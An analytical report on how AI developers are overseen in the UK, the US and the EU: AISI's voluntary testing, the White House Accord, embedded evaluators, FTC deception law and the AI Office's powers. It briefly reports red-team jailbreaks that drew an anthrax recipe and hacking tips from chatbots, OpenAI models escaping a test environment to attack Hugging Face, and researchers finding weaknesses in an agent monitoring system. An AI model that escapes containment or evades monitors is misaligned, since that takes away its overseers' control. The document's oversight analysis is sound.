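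The rule would do less about the court cases over dates. A body that only wants more time could still file a challenge and withdraw it later, as federal institutions do now. Taxpayers cover its legal bills, so the expense is a weak deterrent. A legislature that copied the rule would probably also need to give the court a short deadline.

Comparisons between countries and provinces do not show which model gets records out faster. The best-known ranking comes from the Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian group that promotes the right to information. Its *Canada* (2026) gives the federal Act 95 points out of 150, ranking it 47th among 142 countries, and supports making the Commissioner's orders enforceable. But the ranking scores what a law provides for, and officials can ignore an excellent law. Comparing the provinces by the number of orders would be no better, because a low number can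 mean that institutions answer on time, that mediators settle most disputes, or that requesters have stopped complaining. A fair test would be to send the same requests to similar public bodies in several provinces and time the answers, including those from bodies that first refused.

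## Government AI testers that depend on voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, but it has no investigative or enforcement powers. It must persuade a developer to hand over a model and then to fix any problems. The NTSB, by contrast, can subpoena a manufacturer's records after an airplane crash.

The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models by agreement with developers. Most of the leading developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to temporarily withhold new models from the British testers.

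### What AISI can see and what it can do

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety. Earlier that year he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own. About 100 people work there, many of them from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The government has put £360 million into it, and most of its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, far less than some of them could earn at an AI company.

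Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI their models before releasing them. AISI staff then try to break the models' safeguards. In a test in May 2026, four staff members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused until they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, then gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI also measures what models can do. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours.

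The companies do not tell AISI how they trained their models, so its staff can show that a safeguard fails but may have to guess why.

AISI publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain companies and government agencies. Secrecy is often sensible, since a full account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how a company responded to a private finding, the way anyone can look up how the FAA answered an NTSB recommendation.

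If a developer ignores a finding, AISI cannot delay the release or fine the company, and the company has no duty to respond. AISI can warn ministers and the security services, or publish the finding. Publishing is risky, because a company that feels badly treated can decline to share its next model.

A warning can still help people other than the developer, whether or not the developer changes anything. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. AISI published its own test results six days later. Ministers used them in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), where they told companies to expect more capable attackers.

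### Does the testing change the models?

Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, said in a written government answer to Parliament in April (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". A government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), makes a similar claim about safeguards for cyber tasks and for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

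Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, gives the most specific account. His team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips. He told The New York Times, in an article that The Star republished, that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". He was describing what companies usually do, and did not say what OpenAI had changed.

These accounts all come from the government or its employees, and none of them mentions a particular safeguard that a developer changed. A developer's own description of a fix would be better evidence, and the evidence would be stronger still if AISI repeated the attack and found that it no longer worked. The NTSB did a similar check when it read the Coast Guard's new policies and found that they did not do what the Coast Guard had claimed.

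The claim is still believable. A company has its own reasons to repair a safeguard that a small team can break in six hours, and the repair is usually cheaper than holding back a product. Persuasion should work well in such cases, as it did when the NTSB asked a manufacturer to rewrite a maintenance manual. Persuasion would be much harder if AISI thought a finished model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

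### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Australian campaign letter, *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

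On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

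On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior US official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately.

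The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic again gave no immediate comment, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan said in a London speech that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest.

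Some press accounts claim a stronger causal link between these events than the evidence supports. For example, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

| Claim | Who vouched for it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a letter to MPs |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director, in the same letter |
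| The White House asked two developers to hold back new models | Unnamed sources in Politico, and an unnamed British official |
| The request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Press accounts such as LBC's |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | The AI minister, in a speech |

In the letter, De Zoete cites Anthropic's restriction to American organizations as background to the missing model but does not explain why Anthropic imposed it. The test of GPT-6 Astra is also consistent with the unnamed official's account, since US authorities may have tested it first.

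The minister's announcement was also narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Indian Express, he did not list all the models AISI was testing, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The one model he named came from Google, which was not among the companies in Politico's report. He told reporters he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

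Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap in access to Anthropic's models was probably longer, because AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September. Nobody has said publicly which OpenAI models AISI missed, if any.

Persuasion seems to have worked in the end, but AISI's good relations with the companies were not enough by themselves, and the British government mainly had to persuade the White House. Narayan credited talks with American officials and the developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland.

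### Could a British law have secured the models?

A law could require developers to give AISI a model before they offer it to British customers, and could fine or ban those that refused. Such a law would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations.

The law would matter more for a model that a developer wanted to sell in Britain. In the compliance model from the first section, the chance of detection would be close to 1, because AISI would know if it had never received a model that was on sale. The developer would compare the British penalty with the cost of complying, including anything the US government might do in response. Suppose the developer earns 10 a year from British customers, and defying the White House would cost it 50 in lost contracts and permits. A fine of 100 would not change its decision, because it could stop selling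 in Britain and lose only 10. British users would lose the product, and AISI still would not have the model.

It also matters whether the US government makes a request or issues an order. The June export controls had legal force, and no British statute can release an American company from American law. The September reports describe a request, which a company could more easily resist if British law obliged it to share the model. But the White House might then have issued an order instead.

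A statute would be more useful against a developer reluctant for its own reasons. This concern is older than the 2026 dispute. In 2024, MPs on the science committee worried about reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. No foreign government was said to be blocking access then, so a legal duty backed by a fine might have been enough. Parliament could also require companies operating in Britain to report incidents or explain how they trained a model on sale there.

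The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. AISI can test those without permission once they are released, but by then nobody can recall them.

So a law could probably have given testers access to some models that developers were slow to share, but not to one that the US government was determined to keep within the US. That would require an agreement between the two governments.

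### CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. According to *LLMs on Lockdown*, a newsletter article by Jordamøn (2026), the Trump administration renamed it, dropping the word "safety", and dismissed its founding director. The administration then revived the testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. AISI's figure of over 30 counts models, and one model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI's higher figure does not mean it has done more testing.

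CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI's £360 million appears to cover several years, but the British institute is clearly much better funded.

In June, President Trump issued an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). In May, after Mythos had alarmed national security officials, the White House had been considering making such reviews mandatory. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared that idea to the approval of new medicines.

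Developers face more pressure to cooperate voluntarily in the US than in the UK, however. CAISI cannot punish a developer, but other parts of the US government can, and recently did. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June the export controls forced the company to switch off its best models. These powers give developers good reason to stay on friendly terms with the US government, and AISI has no similar powers to back it.

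This looks a little like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which persuasion works because it is backed by sanctions. But in their design, a company knows which behavior will bring a sanction. The Pentagon acted in March because Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment might decide to have fewer safeguards, which is the opposite of what a safety tester would want.

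American policy was still changing in the autumn. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation by third parties.

### The case for leaving AISI as it is

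British ministers have had many chances to give AISI legal powers, but two who were asked about it in 2025 made no commitment. In July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A medical regulator would then deal with AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. In October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer when asked about binding regulatory functions.

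Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a tool that misreads an X-ray, but it does not address harm that happens before a product is in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No hospital or bank had deployed them, so a regulator of hospitals or banks could not have helped.

The government's better argument is that cooperation has brought AISI a lot of access. In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. A company that shares a model willingly may also answer questions and lend its engineers, while one that is legally required to share it may do only the minimum.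 Narayan said ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, and weeks later AISI missed Mythos 5.1.

Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain, and they doubt that British rules could control systems built abroad. According to Mondaq (2026), when members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because others could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere. This is a fair objection to shutdown powers but a weaker one to testing, since AISI's results on Mythos were useful to British companies even though Britain had no control over the model.

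### The case for a statute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was already calling for statutory powers in 2024. The institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. The MPs' science committee suggested a milder step the same year, asking the next government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing, according to Tech Monitor. Naming developers needs no new law, but it works only if they are embarrassed, and a company may not be embarrassed if it can point to a request from its own government.

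After the Hugging Face attack, the committee's new chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs were away. AISI's handling of the request was odd, because an office without powers relies on Parliament to take up its findings, and the committee was about to recommend new laws.

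Byrne's committee published a report on 18 November that identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models, make companies report incidents or stop an unsafe release. Companies told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The bill would create a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a model's deployment.

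Under the committee's design, the regulator would be separate from AISI, which would continue to provide technical evidence. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator. The committee's design has the same advantage as the NTSB's separation from the FAA, since companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. It also has the same weakness, because the regulator would rely on AISI's experts and a developer would have to assume that whatever it showed AISI could reach the regulator.

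Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead accept that AISI can no longer count on privileged access, and propose that it do more work that doesn't require such access. It could help private testing companies get started and develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. This would make AISI's position more secure, but private testers also need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

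### What had changed by December 2026

No British law gave AISI or anyone else a right to test a model before release, although EU law already provided for compulsory access. The government had once been drafting a bill on frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, but had not passed one. In September Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to overpower or evade human authorities. It had no government sponsorship, and such bills seldom become law.

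The government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was further along, would make essential services, data centres and managed IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers were considering whether to add AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said even this addition might apply only to the victims of an incident, not to the AI companies. She said the minister's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

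On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). AISI had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

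Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage their risks. He wants leaders of the G20 group of large economies to adopt it in Manchester in November 2027. The government also set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. For now, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help.

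## AI developers' voluntary promises and who checks them

AI developers have promised governments that they will give testers early access to their models, protect the models from theft, publish the results of safety tests and let outsiders examine their controls. No public office is responsible for checking whether they keep these promises. Academics, journalists and campaigners do some of the checking, mostly from what the companies publish, and since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside the companies.

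### From the 2023 commitments to the White House Accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key design flaw.

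At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main one was to publish a safety framework explaining how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its models.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each agreed to four layers of control:

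1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

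The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

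The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, but the accord does not say who can do the job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, test a narrow part of them, and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she gains if the rules favor accredited firms like hers, but her objection still holds. One developer could hire a rigorous evaluator next month, another could hire a friendly one in three years, and both could say they had kept the promise.

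### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to find out how well companies had kept the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

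Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. One asks companies to "advance privacy", which could mean many different things.

The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

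Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven got zero, and none got full marks. Companies also scored badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34 per cent. That is odd, because a company that offers a reward for finding flaws has good reason to advertise it.

The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them. But half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so they got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

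All these scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. A company that kept 24 of the 30 promises but published evidence for only 12 would score 40 per cent, while one that kept 15 and published evidence for all 15 would score 50.

The researchers acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. But they argue that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

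The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell the models.

Other assessments broadly agree. A year after the first companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on testing models and marking AI content, and less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. Wang and colleagues use a method similar to that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, and they say such studies almost always find large differences between companies. The agreement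 between these assessments offers limited reassurance because they depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and all of them would probably miss a failure that a company hid well.

### Late reports and unseen computing power

Outsiders can easily see when a company fails to publish something on time. In 2023, Google promised to publish a safety report with each significant new model it released to the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a first report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

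By then the report had been public for months, so the dispute was mainly about timing. The answer depended partly on whether an experimental model counts as released once the public can use it. The critics seem right that it does, since a model can do harm whatever its maker calls it, but no office was responsible for deciding.

Companies besides Google drew similar complaints. In May 2025, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reported that developers often published safety reports months late or not at all, and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report on its Grok models.

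Other promises are almost impossible to check from outside. OpenAI pledged to devote at least a fifth of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety there, said the company had not kept the pledge, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The pledge was more precise than most, but outsiders could not tell whether Leike was right because they could not see how OpenAI used its computers. An evaluator inside the company might be able to check.

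### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Both men made these pledges before their companies signed the accord, so the accord deserves little credit for them.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices, company computers and access to its internal systems.

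OpenAI announced its own program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
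| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Both groups can tell readers how redactions limit their work. Terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) further restrict Apollo, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a useful safeguard, but an employee who knows about a problem may still hesitate to mention it if OpenAI will then be asked to confirm it.

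Critics quickly said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. She said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that in many cases OpenAI could approve the members of the evaluation teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

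OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also described the access it gives as "deep". That may be fair compared with earlier outside tests, but it is not what Altman promised, because employees do not normally need the company's approval to talk to a colleague about their work.

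OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible and notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord calls only for an independent assessment, so OpenAI can satisfy it with much less than employee-like access.

The four groups also differ in how independent their work is likely to be. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will help find and fix problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it would be poorly placed to judge controls it had helped to improve, the conflict Desai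 describes.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the original pledge, but METR is the only evaluator with that much access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no legal right to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

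Even so, METR should now be able to look for evidence that it previously had to request. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, used evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator that has to request evidence can miss a problem because it doesn't know what to ask for.

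It is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but the first came only five days after the announcement and may have drawn little on the new access. In a separate project, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

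### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It cannot punish a company merely for breaking a promise to the White House, but a voluntary promise can become a legal problem if the developer tells customers something false about its safety practices.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning it was likely to affect what customers bought or did. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

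If a developer told business customers that an outside auditor had tested its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is specific, false and likely to matter to a buyer. A case would be harder to prove if the developer had promised only "robust" controls and one of its models escaped from a test. The FTC would have to show what customers understood by "robust" and that the controls fell short of it, and the developer could reply that even good controls sometimes fail.

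Deception law therefore works best on precise promises, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, but a developer's lawyers may advise keeping commitments vague.

The penalty may also come late. A first deception case often ends with an order to stop, and large fines usually follow only if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. If a practice harmed people who never relied on the company's claims, such as the victims of an escaped model, the FTC would more naturally argue that the practice was unfair rather than deceptive. It would then have to prove that the practice substantially harmed consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and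 that the benefits did not outweigh it.

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, as well as documents on safety incidents and safeguards. With both, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what it knew.

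On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November it had not announced formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyze safety incidents. An evaluator's notes could therefore become evidence against the company that gave it access, which may make other developers more cautious about what they show outsiders.

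Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the president's AI task force, so developers must report security incidents to a body co-led by the head of an agency that could sue them. This gives developers another reason to disclose less, but also makes it harder for the FTC to overlook a serious incident.

States may get to court first. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it violated consumer protection law and harmed children who use ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California filed its own suit in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company.

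Anthropic has told potential investors that the FTC inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change the design of its models. This warning suggests that the company takes the FTC's powers seriously, whereas no one can show that it takes the accord's "morally binding" terms seriously. The warning does not mean that Anthropic expects to lose, because companies list almost every conceivable risk when they sell shares.

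## The EU AI Office

The AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which gained enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company, whereas AISI sees a model only if the developer agrees. In the first four months, the Commission publicly used only its power to demand information.

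The powers come from the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. They must test the models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological attacks, hacking and loss of control among the harms. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these further duties still apply when a model is released under an open licence.

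### From a letter to a recall

The Act gives the Commission powers of increasing severity, much like the enforcement pyramid. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to supply documents and information. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines.

If the provider's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also evaluate a model after its scientific panel of 60 independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission can appoint panel members to do the testing. The provider must give them access through an API or other technical means, which can include access to source code (Christoph, 2026,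 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict sales of the model or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts these commitments, it can close the matter and make them legally binding, which the commitments in the White House Accord were not.

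Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to comply with an information request, gives misleading answers, ignores a measure the Commission has ordered or refuses access to its model. The Commission can impose a fine without ordering a measure first.

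Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such ceiling. He may have taken it from Article 99, which according to Mondaq sets those figures for providers of AI systems that mislead national authorities. A lower ceiling would reward companies for withholding information. A company with sales of €20 billion that was hiding a serious breach could be fined up to €600 million if it cooperated, but only up to €200 million if it refused. Under a single ceiling, refusing would save the company money only if the Commission chose to punish refusal more lightly than the breach.

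The ceiling on fines is less severe for a fast-growing company because it is based on the previous year's sales. If a company's sales rise from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, the largest possible fine is still €600 million, or 1 per cent of the new sales. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it or change the amount.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
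|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests in August and in the autumn |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Accept binding commitments, or order changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None |

### The year without powers

Providers had to meet their obligations from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not compel them to do anything. The office helped produce guidance and talked to companies. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach in this period "very cooperative". His firm represents providers, so he saw the supervision first-hand, though from their side.

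Access to models depended on each company's goodwill. By early June 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model. Anthropic had not, although the Commission described its talks with the company as constructive, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

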